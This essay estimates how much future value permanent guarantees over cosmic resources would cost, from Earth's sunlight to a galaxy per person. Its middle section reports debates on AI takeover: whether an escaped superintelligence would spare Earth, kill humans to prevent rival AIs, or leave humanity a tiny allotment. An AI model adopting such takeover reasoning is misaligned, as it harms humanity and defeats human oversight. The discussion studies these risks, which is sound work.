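# How much future value would a minimal floor of permanent guarantees cost?

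## What a permanent floor is and how its cost is measured

A minimal floor is a short list of guarantees that a civilization means to keep forever while it leaves everything else open. The idea belongs to a debate about what people should decide in advance if advanced AI makes it possible to settle other stars and to make rules that no later generation can undo. Supporters want to protect a few guarantees from later politics, bargaining or war, for instance that nobody alive today ends up with nothing. Opponents worry that a rule that holds forever, over everything humanity's descendants could ever reach, will also apply in circumstances its makers never imagined, and may shut out futures much better than the ones they were trying to protect. Arithmetic can at least partly answer how much better those futures would be and how likely it is that anyone would have reached them.

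Much of the recent discussion goes back to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments hold off the creation of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) until 2040. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its epilogue and a supplement on space governance, people hold permanent property rights over cosmic resources and may sell them. *Contra the AI 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that free sale would create a permanent underclass. It also describes a stricter alternative, a floor in the form of a resource share, in which everyone would receive an allocation that they could not sell, pledge as collateral or lease out for a thousand years.

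A floor can also limit growth. In *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, argues that if settlers may keep whatever star systems they reach first, they have a reason to burn the energy of whole stars to make their probes slightly faster. Forethought proposes putting an AI guardian on every probe to stop launches that break agreed limits on such racing.

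Bans are the easiest floors to state, but they can be hard to define. The AI 2040 supplement discusses bans on torture and slavery. A reader commenting on *AI 2040 Plan A* at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, welcomed its statement that setting the precise bounds might require reflection by a superintelligent AI. One unsolved sub-problem is how to define a negative experience exactly.

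These proposals are floors because their guarantees are permanent and few. The LessWrong essay also suggests a different scheme, in which people divide up everything within 1,000 light-years now and leave each more distant shell of space to a later competition or civic process. Most of that scheme is not a floor, because people can use each round to correct the mistakes of the one before.

### Foreclosed value

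The natural way to price a floor is to compare the best future that people could reach with it against the best future that they could reach without it. The lost fraction is the foreclosed value:

L = 1 − V(best future with the floor) / V(best future without it)

L is zero if the best possible future would keep the guarantee anyway, no matter how many worse futures would break it, and one if the floor rules out everything of value.

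The V in the formula needs a definition, because it is not obvious what it means for one future to be twice as good as another. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) define it using gambles in *No Easy Eutopia*. They call a future eutopia if it is nearly as good as the best that humanity could feasibly achieve. Eutopia counts as exactly twice as good as some lesser future if a fair coin flip between eutopia and near-term extinction is as good a prospect as the certainty of that lesser future. If the coin flip is the better prospect, eutopia is more than twice as good.

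Repeating the comparison with other odds gives a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill set extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future", the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, at 1. A future has a value of 0.3 if it is exactly as good as a 30% chance of the best feasible future and a 70% chance of extinction. L, the share of value a floor forecloses, is 10% if the best future with the floor, guaranteed, is as good as a 90% chance of the best future without it and a 10% chance of extinction. Someone who would choose the floor even over a 99% chance of the best future without it and a 1% chance of extinction thinks L is below 1%.

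This measure only works for moral views that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, the usual foundation for expected utility. Such a view can compare any two uncertain prospects, and its comparisons are transitive. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it decides a comparison, and mixing the same third prospect into both sides leaves the ranking unchanged. L may be undefined for a view that treats some futures as incomparable, since it violates the first condition. The ratio is also meaningless on a view that ranks even the best feasible future below extinction, which is the zero point.

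Using the scale does not commit anyone to consequentialism, the doctrine that outcomes alone decide whether an act is right. MacAskill (2025) makes the same point about his whole project in *Better Futures*. A person may hold that everyone has a right to some share of the world's resources and defend that share even if L is large. L still measures the size of the sacrifice.

### Where the costs come from

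A floor can have four kinds of cost. A share cost arises when a guaranteed use ties up resources that would have done more good elsewhere. A delay cost arises when expansion has to wait, because stars keep burning and distant galaxies move out of reach in the meantime. An exclusion cost is what people lose when a rule forbids a kind of future better than any it permits. The fourth cost arises because a permanent rule cannot be revised, so later people, knowing more, lose whatever they would have gained by choosing differently.

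If value grows in proportion to resources, the share cost is L = s(1 − q), where s is the fraction of all resources the floor reserves and q is the value of the guaranteed use per unit of resources, relative to the best use. Reserving a tenth of all resources for a use one fifth as good as the best loses 8% of the achievable value, and reserving them for the best use loses nothing. People who seem to disagree about how much a share floor should reserve often actually disagree about how good the guaranteed use is.

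### The chance that a floor binds, and the good it can do

L compares two best cases. Nobody knows which future would actually arrive, so a second figure is useful:

expected loss = (probability that the floor binds) × (average loss when it binds)

A floor binds in a future that would have violated it if nobody had imposed it. If a floor binds in one future out of five, and those futures lose an average of a tenth of the best feasible value, the expected loss is 2%. A floor that binds in one future out of fifty and eliminates all value when it does has the same expected loss, though most people would feel quite differently about adopting it.

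The expected loss can be well below L, because a floor can remove less value from a future that would not have been very good anyway. MacAskill thinks that if humanity survives this century, we should still expect the future to reach less than 10% of the best feasible value. If the figure were 10%, a floor that halved the value of every such future would lower expected value by 5 points on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best feasible future is 100, even if the floor's L were 50%.

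A floor can also add value, because some of the futures it prevents would have been terrible. Forethought's examples include a star system whose rulers create suffering on an astronomical scale, and one that sets off false vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy every particle in its path. Physicists don't know whether this is possible. An estimate of the value lost to a floor should subtract these gains.

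In MacAskill's illustrative example, we have an 80% chance of surviving the century, and the future is worth 10% of the best feasible one if we do, so the present outlook is worth 8%. A floor that cut the value of every surviving future by a twentieth would have to raise the chance of survival from 80% to a little over 84% to break even, since 0.842 × 0.095 ≈ 0.08. The 10% figure doesn't affect this result because it multiplies both sides. In general, a floor with proportional cost c must raise the chance of survival from S to more than S / (1 − c) to increase the expected value of the future.

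So if a floor's only benefit is to prevent a catastrophe of zero value, its proportional cost should be no greater than the chance of that catastrophe. If the chance of survival is 80%, the floor is worth giving up at most a fifth of the value of the surviving futures. If it is 99%, a figure MacAskill also considers, the most is one hundredth. This limit doesn't apply to floors that prevent futures worse than extinction, because there is no fixed limit to how much value they save.

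The calculation treats survival as the only thing a floor can improve, which is too narrow. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) criticise Maxipok, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's principle that people who care about the long term should concentrate overwhelmingly on reducing existential risk. They argue that it implicitly assumes nearly every outcome is either close to worthless or close to the best. If they are right, values, institutions and distributions of power that become fixed early can make the future much better or worse within that range. A floor would be fixed in this way, so it could improve many middling futures, but it could also prevent people from improving a good one.

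### The cosmic endowment

Most of the large numbers in this debate come from the size of the cosmic endowment that a floor would govern, which is all the matter and energy that a civilization starting from Earth could ever reach and use. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates the endowment's outer limit from the standard model of cosmology.

The limit exists because the expansion of space is speeding up. Gravity holds together the 55 galaxies of the Local Group, including ours, but the distances between such groups keep growing, and in the long run they will double about every 12 billion years. On a map that expands along with space, so that galaxies stay in place, a light ray that leaves Earth today covers less and less distance as time goes on, and its total distance is finite. It will eventually pass every galaxy that is now within 16.5 billion light-years, but it will never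 reach any galaxy beyond that. Nothing travels faster than light, so no ship, signal or other effect that starts from here now can reach those galaxies either. Astronomers can see out to 46.4 billion light-years, so less than 5% of the galaxies in view are within reach, even in principle.

Ord estimates the number of galaxies in the sphere by multiplying its volume by an estimated density of 0.0009 galaxies per cubic million light-years. He rounds the result from about 17.5 billion to 20 billion because galaxies vary so much and the estimate is uncertain. Together these galaxies hold between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars, or roughly 50 billion to 5 trillion per galaxy. The stars' average mass is half that of the Sun.

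The Milky Way shines at about 4 × 10³⁷ watts and the whole reachable region at about 4 × 10⁴⁶. The region has about 20 billion galaxies, so the average one shines at around 2 × 10³⁶ watts, a twentieth as much as ours. For comparison, the sunlight that strikes the Earth comes to 2 × 10¹⁷ watts, and humanity currently controls about 1.2 × 10¹³.

These are upper limits, and some of the assumptions behind them are generous. Ships that average a tenth of the speed of light would reach only a tenth as far, and so have access to a thousandth of the volume, or around 20 million galaxies. 98% of all matter is either dark matter, which nobody knows how to use, or gas spread very thinly between the galaxies. On the other hand, stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into starlight, whereas matter falling into a black hole releases 5.7% of its mass as light, so a civilization that learned to exploit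 black holes might have much more energy than it could get from starlight.

Uncertainty about how many galaxies are within reach matters more if the floor guarantees a fixed number of galaxies than if it guarantees a share of them. If value is proportional to resources, reserving 1% of all reachable galaxies gives up at most 1% of future value, whether there are 20 billion or 20 million. Reserving a billion galaxies would take 5% of 20 billion but would be impossible with only 20 million.

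The standard model of cosmology could also be wrong about the future, because it assumes that dark energy, whatever is driving the accelerating expansion of the universe, is constant. Cosmologists describe dark energy by w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, which is −1 if dark energy is constant. Ord reports that measurements put w within about 10% of −1. If w were above −1/3, expansion would no longer accelerate and there would be no finite limit on the galaxies that one could reach. Heyl, in *The Long-Term Future of Space Travel*, finds the same threshold by calculating the paths of rockets through an expanding universe. Ord doubts that resources would be infinite in practice even then, because most matter may decay before anyone arrives and other civilizations would eventually be in the way.

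### Linear and bounded views

People who agree on every figure above can still disagree widely about what a floor costs if they disagree about how value increases with resources.

On a linear view, value grows in proportion to the resources that people use well, so twice as many flourishing galaxies are twice as good. The standard example is total utilitarianism, which adds up everyone's wellbeing. On a bounded view, value approaches a maximum as resources grow, so each extra galaxy adds less than the one before. Bounded views are closer to how most people seem to feel about, for example, the difference between ten billion and eleven billion wonderful galaxies.

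Suppose a floor reserves 10% of the 20 billion reachable galaxies for a purpose that adds nothing of value, leaving 18 billion. On a linear view, L = 1 − 18/20 = 10%. For a bounded view, take the simple formula V = R / (R + k), where R is the number of galaxies in good use and k is the number at which value reaches half its maximum. If k is one galaxy, L is less than one part in 100 billion.

| Galaxies left for the best use | L, linear view | L, bounded view, half the maximum at 1 galaxy | L, bounded view, half the maximum at 10 billion galaxies |
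|---|---|---|---|
| 18 billion | 10% | about 6 parts in a trillion | 3.6% |
| 10 billion | 50% | about 5 parts in 100 billion | 25% |
| 1 | all but 1 part in 20 billion | 50% | all but about 1 part in 7 billion |

The last column shows that a floor can cost a lot even on a bounded view. For the cost to be small, the bound must also be low, meaning that a small part of the endowment is enough to get most of the way to it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the most natural bounded view limits the value of the whole universe, which probably contains vast numbers of other civilizations far outside our reach. Humanity could add only a tiny increment to that total, and any smooth curve is almost straight over a tiny increment, so in practice this view is almost linear. For most floors to cost little, the bound has to apply to the difference that humanity itself makes, and views of that type have awkward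 implications elsewhere. This is part of why Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that most plausible moral views are fussy, meaning that only a narrow range of futures comes close to the best.

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a common-sense utopia in which a hundred billion people at any one time live in our solar system, free, at peace and wonderfully happy. For illustration, they score it 0.0001 on an unbounded view and 0.8 on bounded ones. Someone with the unbounded view would give up that utopia for a gamble between the best feasible future and extinction if the chance of the best future were better than 1 in 10,000. Someone with a bounded view would want a chance better than 80%. A floor that confined humanity to this utopia would have an L of 99.99% on the unbounded view and 20% on the bounded one.

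The obvious way to handle uncertainty about which view is right is to average across the views, but this assumes that the gap between extinction and the best feasible future is equally important on every view, which Moorhouse and MacAskill think is implausible. With a third of one's confidence in the unbounded view and a third in each of two bounded ones, averaging puts the common-sense utopia at about 0.53. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the reachable universe was more than a billion times larger than anyone had thought. If the gap is always set to 1, learning this should have made a person give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its former weight in choices about things of known size. That seems backwards, because the discovery meant that more was at stake on that view. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss two more plausible methods without settling on either.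 One adjusts the scales by a statistical rule, so that in general no view has higher stakes than another. The other compares views in pairs by what they agree on, such as how bad a given amount of suffering is. Under both, the unbounded view has more influence on choices between futures that are better than extinction.

Consider someone with 10% confidence in the linear view and 90% in a bounded view with a low limit. By simple averaging, they would put the cost of the floor that reserves a tenth of the galaxies at about 1%. Either of the other two methods would give a higher cost, possibly much closer to the full 10%.

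## Leaving the Earth and its sunlight to humanity

The smallest material guarantee in this debate would leave the Earth intact and let sunlight keep reaching it, whatever happens to the rest of the universe. It comes up mostly in discussions of what a superintelligent AI would do if it escaped human control, because a human government would hardly need a rule against dismantling its own planet. An AI that honoured the guarantee would give up very little value, but people disagree about whether it would do so.

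### The Earth's share of the Sun

Sunlight spreads out evenly in all directions, so at the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, it covers a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth intercepts a disc with an area of πr², where r is the planet's radius. Its share of the Sun's output is therefore

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,370 km and orbits 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, or 4.5 parts in 10 billion.

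Harry (2026), in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun*, puts the sunlight that reaches the Earth at 173,000 terawatts, or 5.4 × 10³⁴ joules over ten billion years. At its present output of about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, the Sun would emit 1.2 × 10⁴⁴ joules in that time, so the Earth's share of the Sun's output is the same. Harry multiplies today's sunlight by the number of years, so this isn't an independent check.

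An AI that left the Earth its sunlight would give up at least 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. Suppose it surrounds the Sun with a swarm of solar collectors (a Dyson swarm) at ten times the Sun's radius, the distance Harry assumes. The Sun is much wider than the Earth, so for people to still see all of it, the swarm would need a gap nearly as wide as the Sun. That gap would be about 0.2% of the swarm's area. Almost all the light coming through would miss the Earth, and the AI would need more collectors farther out to catch it.

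A permanent guarantee also has to outlast the Sun. Harry expects the brightening Sun to make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. He proposes a sunshade and an artificial sun that fuses hydrogen and helium from the gas giants, which hold enough fuel for 9.1 quadrillion years. The energy would come to about 0.04% of what the Sun emits in ten billion years. He also suggests collecting the thin gas between the stars, which could keep the Earth lit for 14.8 nonillion (1.48 × 10³¹) years and would use up 70 billion solar masses, as much matter as a large galaxy has in its stars. A guarantee that lasted as long as physics allowed would therefore take far more resources than one that lasted as long as the Sun.

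Keeping the Sun whole would be a much larger promise. *On Eating the Sun* (2025), an essay on LessWrong, notes that the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light-years, and that anyone building computers on a huge scale would want mass-energy. Producing sunlight uses up less than 0.1% of the Sun's mass, so leaving the Sun alone means giving up nearly the whole star. One reader, commenting on the essay, predicted that people would never dismantle the Sun under even a vaguely democratic system, because most of them will want to live on Earth in their physical bodies. The Sun is one of at least 10²¹ stars within reach.

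### The Earth's matter and the delay

The Earth weighs 6 × 10²⁴ kg. By Harry's inventory, that is about half of the solid matter in the solar system, excluding the giant planets and the remote Oort cloud. But the Earth is harder to mine than Mercury. Lifting a kilogram off the Earth for good takes 63 megajoules, compared with 9 for Mercury. Taking the whole Earth apart would use roughly a week of the Sun's entire output, compared with little more than an hour's worth for Mercury. Harry estimates that collectors for 1% of the Sun's output would use 0.7% of Mercury's mass. At that rate, collectors for all of the Sun's output would need about 70% of Mercury and none of the Earth.

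The larger loss comes from delay. All our factories are on the Earth, and an AI willing to ruin the planet could expand them until the oceans boil. An AI that has to keep the Earth habitable must stop much sooner, because nearly all the power that industry uses ends up as heat. If power use reached 1% of incoming sunlight, roughly a hundred times what humanity uses today, the planet would warm by about one degree before any feedbacks. Growth beyond that would have to happen in space.

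How long this delays expansion depends on how much industry is already in space. In a simple model, industry doubles in size every D years wherever it is, and when growth on the Earth has to stop, the industry in space is a fraction f of the size of the industry on the ground. The delay is the time that space industry needs to catch up:

delay = D × log₂(1/f)

If f is one thousandth, catching up takes ten doublings. With a doubling time of one year, which Harry assumes for mining drones, the delay is ten years. If industry doubles every week, the delay is ten weeks, or about three weeks if f is one tenth. Launch capacity shouldn't be the bottleneck, because even at 1% efficiency, an AI that used the whole heat allowance for launches could send up about 700 million tonnes a month.

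Most published guesses are at the short end of this range. In a comment on Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano guessed that keeping the Earth livable would delay an AI by "more like a month than a year", or by hours or days on views where AI progress is extremely fast. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), says the delay is probably less than a month and very likely less than a year.

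Each year of waiting puts about 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable universe out of range. So the costs compare as follows, on a linear view and with 20 billion galaxies within reach:

| What the floor gives up | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| The Earth's sunlight | about 4 parts in 10³⁰ of all starlight |
| The Earth's matter | at most 6 parts in 10²⁷ of the matter in stars |
| One month | about 1.5 parts in 10¹¹, or a third of a galaxy |
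| One year | about 2 parts in 10¹⁰, or three to four galaxies |
| Ten years | about 2 parts in 10⁹, or 36 galaxies |

A month's delay forecloses more than a billion billion times as much future value as giving up the sunlight, so the sunlight figure that people usually quote is almost no guide to the actual loss. That loss is still tiny, since even the ten-year delay gives an L, or foreclosed value, of only about two billionths.

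### Whether an AI would pay

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about superintelligence, argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) that it is a mistake to take comfort in how little an AI would lose by leaving us the Earth's sunlight. That sunlight is the same fraction of the Sun's output as $77 is of the French billionaire Bernard Arnault's $170 billion, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he would hardly notice the loss. An AI that can use all the energy it gets does slightly worse if it leaves a gap in its swarm of solar collectors, and it has no reason to accept even a slight loss unless it cares about something on the Earth.

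Yudkowsky also doubts that we could pay for the light, because people may not be able to turn $77 worth of sunlight into something the AI values more than what it could make from the same sunlight. Comparative advantage means that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it doesn't guarantee that people could do this. After cars arrived, people sent horses to glue factories because the horses' work no longer paid for their hay.

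Yudkowsky's argument also depends on some AI wanting all the energy, not just a few gigawatts. He expects this because companies keep training AIs on harder problems, which rewards persistence. If an AI escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another.

As a claim about an AI that doesn't care about us at all, this seems right to me as far as it goes, and

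 it is all that Yudkowsky sets out to show. The analogy is weaker. Readers pointed out that Arnault has given roughly $100 million to charity, a share of his fortune more than a million times larger than the Earth's share of sunlight. He refuses strangers partly because billions of them could ask, and there is only one Earth to ask for. Another reader replied that humans wouldn't be the only candidates, since a superintelligence might just as well favour other species or the older AI models that led up to it. Still, leaving alone something that already exists is an easier favour to grant than a gift of money.

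Christiano estimates that killing us would increase an AI's resources by between a billionth and a trillionth, so even a tiny preference for or against our survival would determine whether it spared us. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. Humanity spends far more than that on things people hardly care about, such as respect for gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilization that made it, and no good reason to be confident that it wouldn't.

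Whether this works depends on what it means for an AI to care a little. An AI that adds up everything it values on a single linear scale will accept a month's delay only if it values an intact Earth more than the third of a galaxy it would lose, which is between 15 billion and 1.5 trillion stars put to its favourite use. Such an AI could value us as highly as a billion stars and still kill us. If the AI instead divides its resources among its concerns in proportion to their weight, and our survival has a billionth of the weight, it would set aside 20 galaxies for our survival, about 60 times what it would lose by the delay.

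A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* similarly objected that someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents will spend all their money on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Greenblatt replied that by slight caring he means being willing to spend a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. He thinks this is a natural way to care, since even fairly utilitarian people probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. The reader agreed that some humans and parliaments work like this but thought it a bad fit for AIs trained by reward through reinforcement learning. Nobody can test either claim on a superintelligence yet.

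Estimates differ accordingly. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps an 85% chance that AIs that took over would be at least slightly motivated to keep humans alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motivation wouldn't be enough. One reader accepted the reasoning but put the chance that such AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%.

Competition could stop even an AI that cares about humanity from sparing the Earth. If all AIs wait a month, they lose a third of a galaxy between them, but if only one waits, its rivals may take nearly everything. Christiano thinks such conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover, and Greenblatt lists it among the cases in which an AI's slight concern for humans wouldn't be enough to protect them. This is the best argument for protecting the Earth with a binding rule instead of relying on goodwill. If every AI has to obey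 the rule, none falls behind its rivals, and together they lose only the third of a galaxy.

An AI that cares about people but not the planet also has options that use fewer resources. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky calculates that 800 gigawatts would sustain everyone alive, which is about five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Greenblatt notes that an AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software for perhaps a trillionth of its resources. Soares suspects that an AI with some fondness for humanity would build an improved imitation of it, much as people who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to end the suffering of wild animals.

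Soares also gives a reason, unrelated to sunlight, for an AI to kill us. People who have built one superintelligence could build another, and he thinks it would be easier to get rid of them than to monitor them forever. The researcher Carl Shulman replied that several superintelligent police per person would use few resources compared with the food and energy that the person uses anyway.

Even an AI that gives human welfare no weight may have economic reasons not to take everything. *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) models such an AI, which can either trade with people or steal from them. If people can move to the territory of a rival AI, each AI has to limit what it takes. If they can't, a patient AI still leaves them enough to keep producing. An AI with no long-term stake in humanity may pay in advance for goods, since it can't steal what nobody has made yet.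 Thompson concludes that the worst outcome requires a short-sighted AI that people can neither punish nor escape.

All of these mechanisms except punishment depend on people making something the AI wants and can't get elsewhere with fewer resources. This may be true in the first years after a takeover. Once the AI can make better use of the Earth's land and light than people can, Yudkowsky's point about the horses applies, and under Thompson's model the AI has no reason to keep the planet as it is.

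### Safe, with almost nothing

This arrangement looks much worse from humanity's side. Vladimir Nesov, a contributor to LessWrong, thinks a likely result of the present course of AI development is what he calls permanent disempowerment. AIs that care about us slightly would let humanity survive and live well on a fixed, tiny allotment, but would keep almost all the cosmic endowment for themselves.

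If the allotment is the Earth and its sunlight, humanity gets about 4 parts in 10³⁰ of the starlight within reach. The AIs give up about 1 part in 66 billion of what they could have had, assuming a month's delay. If value is proportional to resources and nothing the AIs do with the rest has any value, humanity loses practically everything. The guarantee doesn't cause that loss, since without it there might be no humans left. But a guarantee of at least the Earth has an L close to zero only while people remain free to acquire more. If it becomes a final settlement that also limits humanity to the Earth, its L is close to one on these assumptions.

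People would eventually notice the allotment's limits. A given amount of matter can only do so much computing, so nobody living on the allotment could grow into a mind on the scale of the AIs in charge. When resources run short in the very distant future, a small allotment will also support fewer people or shorter lives than a larger one.

It is unclear how much this matters to people today. Shulman thinks most people care much more about whether they and their families are killed than about who controls the cosmic endowment, and that it is misleading to warn them of certain death when the real worry is the endowment. Soares, who cares mostly about the endowment, suspects many people would find on reflection that they care about more than their own pleasant lives.

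Humanity is currently the only known claimant to these resources, and it will lose that position when it creates AIs that can compete for them. Nesov would therefore rather people wait, for as long as a thousand years if necessary, than accept a sliver of the resources within ten years.

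## A star or a galaxy for every person alive

If the Earth and its sunlight are almost none of the endowment, people could ask for a share of the rest of the universe for each person alive. A megawatt, a star or a galaxy per person would be generous by today's standards, but giving everyone a galaxy would take about 2 × 10³⁰ times as much of the endowment as giving everyone a megawatt.

### What each unit costs

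A megawatt for each of about 8 billion people comes to 8 × 10¹⁵ watts, or 2 parts in 100 billion of the Sun's output. Each person would have nearly 700 times as much power as the average person has now. They couldn't use it all on Earth, because the total equals nearly 5% of the sunlight that reaches the planet, and the waste heat would cause 4 or 5 degrees of warming before any feedbacks.

Giving every person alive one star would take 8 billion of the 10²¹ to 10²³ stars that Ord estimates are within reach, or between 8 parts in 100 trillion and 8 parts in a trillion. The average star within reach gives off only between a thousandth and a tenth as much light as the Sun, but this is still at least 4 × 10¹⁷ megawatts. A single galaxy could supply all 8 billion stars, since even one with 50 billion, the low end of the range for an average galaxy, has six times as many as needed.

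Giving every person alive one galaxy would take 8 billion of the 20 billion galaxies within reach, or 40%. The share would be 46% using Ord's figure before rounding, 17.5 billion.

| Guarantee per person | Total for 8 billion people | Share of the endowment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 8 × 10¹⁵ watts | about 2 parts in 10³¹ of all starlight |
| 1 star | 8 billion stars | 8 parts in 10¹⁴ to 8 parts in 10¹² of all stars |
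| 1 galaxy | 8 billion galaxies | 40% to 46% of all galaxies |

If value is linear in resources, these shares are also the most that the guarantees could reduce future value, which would happen if the reserved resources did no good at all. If value is bounded and reaches half its maximum at one galaxy, even the galaxy guarantee would reduce future value by at most about 3 parts in 100 billion.

There may not be enough galaxies for everyone to have one. The number within reach grows with the cube of the speed of travel, and ships would have to average about 74% of the speed of light to reach 8 billion, one for each person alive. At a tenth of the speed of light, there would be one galaxy for every 400 people. *Carving up the future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, jokingly advises readers not to settle for less than three galaxies, but an equal division would give each person only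 two and a half, even if ships travelled at the speed of light.

Most owners would also never receive a message from anyone they sent to their galaxies. Ord calculates that a ship leaving now at the speed of light could reach about 2 billion galaxies and still send a message home. A message sent from farther away would never arrive, because space is expanding. If everyone alive had one of the nearest 8 billion galaxies, about 6 billion people would have to move there themselves or send agents whose reports would never reach them.

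### Promises that grow

All of these figures assume 8 billion claimants, with none added later. With that number fixed, guaranteeing each person a set amount takes a smaller share of all resources if more turn out to be within reach, while guaranteeing a set percentage takes the same share.

However, people who receive a fixed amount can fall behind quickly. In the AI 2040 scenario, governments pay everyone a dividend pegged to the production of computing power. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), an Astral Codex Ten post by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, the dividend rises from $25,000 a year per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. If governments had fixed it at $25,000, people would have received one sixty-fourth as much in 2035.

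A promise uses more resources if it also gives the same amount to every new person, because the total then grows with the population. The table shows how long it would take to use up everything within reach.

| Guarantee for each person, including new ones | Doublings of the population until nothing is left | Years at 1% growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 megawatt | 102 | about 7,100 |
| 1 star | 37 to 44 | about 2,600 to 3,000 |
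| 1 galaxy | 1.3 | about 90 |

Promising each person a megawatt instead of a galaxy takes 2 × 10³⁰ times less power at the start, but it allows for only about 100 more doublings of the population. Those doublings could take a long time if people have children in the ordinary way, but very little time if people can copy themselves as software and each copy counts as a person. With one doubling a day, the claims would exceed the light of every reachable star after 102 days.

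In practice, a promise to a growing population would fail much sooner, because the number of claimants can grow exponentially while the volume of space that ships have reached grows at most with the cube of time. After 3,000 years, no ship could be more than 3,000 light-years from Earth.

One way to fix this, raised in a discussion on LessWrong, is to count a person and all their clones as one claimant. But people could also have many children and shape them to share their values, and a rule against that would be much harder to write and enforce. A simpler fix is to have descendants divide the original share among themselves, so the total never grows. If everyone started with a star and the population doubled 40 times, each person would still have at least 360 gigawatts, or 360,000 times the megawatt guarantee. So a promise of one star to each person alive on a certain date, with descendants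 inheriting, would only ever take a small share of resources and would leave people comfortably off for a very long time.

### How AI 2040 would divide space

The epilogue and space governance supplement that the AI Futures Project published with AI 2040 in July 2026 describe a much larger distribution. People may trade their cosmic claims for things on Earth, within limits set by a few universal rights such as freedom from torture and slavery. In one plan, 10% of resources go to people who behaved altruistically. The supplement also discusses making people wait before they can sell, and possibly releasing resources in tenths, with the first released immediately, the second after a century, the third after a millennium, and the rest later still.

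Alexander says the team took this material out of the main text because they worried policymakers in Washington would be put off by the details of galaxy auctions. The material is also less of a plan than it looks, because in the scenario superintelligent AIs first solve whatever philosophical problems can be solved and then help human governments plan the future.

A claim that people can sell is not strictly a floor, because someone who sells it may end up with nothing. This is the main complaint in the LessWrong essay against the epilogue. The essay compares the scheme to the privatization of Russian industry after the Soviet Union fell. Ordinary people received vouchers for shares in state companies and mostly sold them cheaply, and within a decade a few owners had gained control.

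A reader who commented on the scenario doubted that this would happen with galaxies. If everyone gets a ten-billionth of the endowment, which is about two galaxies, there may not be enough money on Earth to buy out more than a small minority. People with a dividend of $1.6 million a year would also feel less pressure to sell than Russians did in the 1990s. But many people who want an ordinary life on Earth would place almost no value on a galaxy they could never visit, and might sell it for almost anything. I expect indifference would matter more than poverty here, so concentration still seems likely unless some rule prevents it.

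The LessWrong essay argues that this matters because the energy in a thousand galaxies could keep someone alive about a thousand times as long as the energy in one, so the poorer person would die a thousand times sooner because of how wealth was distributed when advanced AI arrived. The arithmetic is right, but even the shorter life would be extraordinarily long. Over ten billion years, an average star gives off enough energy to run a human body for at least 4 × 10³¹ years, if someone could store it all. Whether the next factor of a thousand matters depends on whether a person would still value extra years in proportion to their number, as the linear view values galaxies.

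The essay's argument about the present is better. If people expect to keep forever whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives, they have a reason to grab as much as they can first, even by cutting corners on safety. The supplement itself warns that people who expect bargaining power to determine their share will compete for power instead of cooperating to reduce risk. Reserving 10% for altruists might help, but the essay points out that people would learn to satisfy whatever measure of altruism the judges used.

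It prefers a share that nobody can sell. Many countries already ban the sale of organs, and Americans can't sign away their Social Security benefits. A ban on sales would make the share a real floor, but it would also prevent trades that both sides want.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, give reasons that apply on both sides. They rank ways of redistributing wealth after AI replaces most labour by how much control people get over the capital that produces it:

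- With philanthropy, people depend on the continued goodwill of the owners.
- With a universal basic income, the state pays everyone cash, and people influence the owners only through the government.
- With a sovereign wealth fund, the state owns capital and pays out the dividends.
- With universal basic capital, people own assets themselves, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- With "kill switches", people could also physically shut down the machines they own.

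A guaranteed megawatt is like a basic income if someone else runs the solar collectors, while owning a star is more like having basic capital. The difference matters if political support for payments fades once people's labour is worthless. Trammell and Ho note that rich countries already support many people whose work earns little, such as the elderly, so support won't necessarily fade.

They think governments usually do better to give people cash and let them decide what to buy, unless there is a special reason not to. One such reason is that people might save too little. Another is that concentrated ownership might harm everyone else, especially if the richest could turn their wealth into armies of drones. Both are also reasons to restrict sales of the shares. The second applies only if the protected shares are a large part of the total, since owners of 8 billion stars would have no power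 over someone who owned everything else.

Under the LessWrong essay's other proposal, people would divide only the nearest 1,000 light-years now and leave each further 1,000-light-year shell for later. The first sphere has only about ten million stars, far fewer than one per person. Reaching the edge of the endowment would take about 16.5 million rounds, averaging around 1,200 galaxies each, so almost everything would stay open to revision.

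Releasing a tenth at a time, as the supplement suggests, gives up flexibility faster. It could also waste resources if nobody settled each tenth before its release. Suppose each wait is ten times as long as the one before, and the last tenth is released after 10 billion years. By then, on Ord's estimates, 80% of the galaxies in that tenth would be out of reach, and people would lose about 10% of the endowment across the whole schedule. They could avoid most of this loss by sending caretakers to settle the galaxies and hold them in trust.

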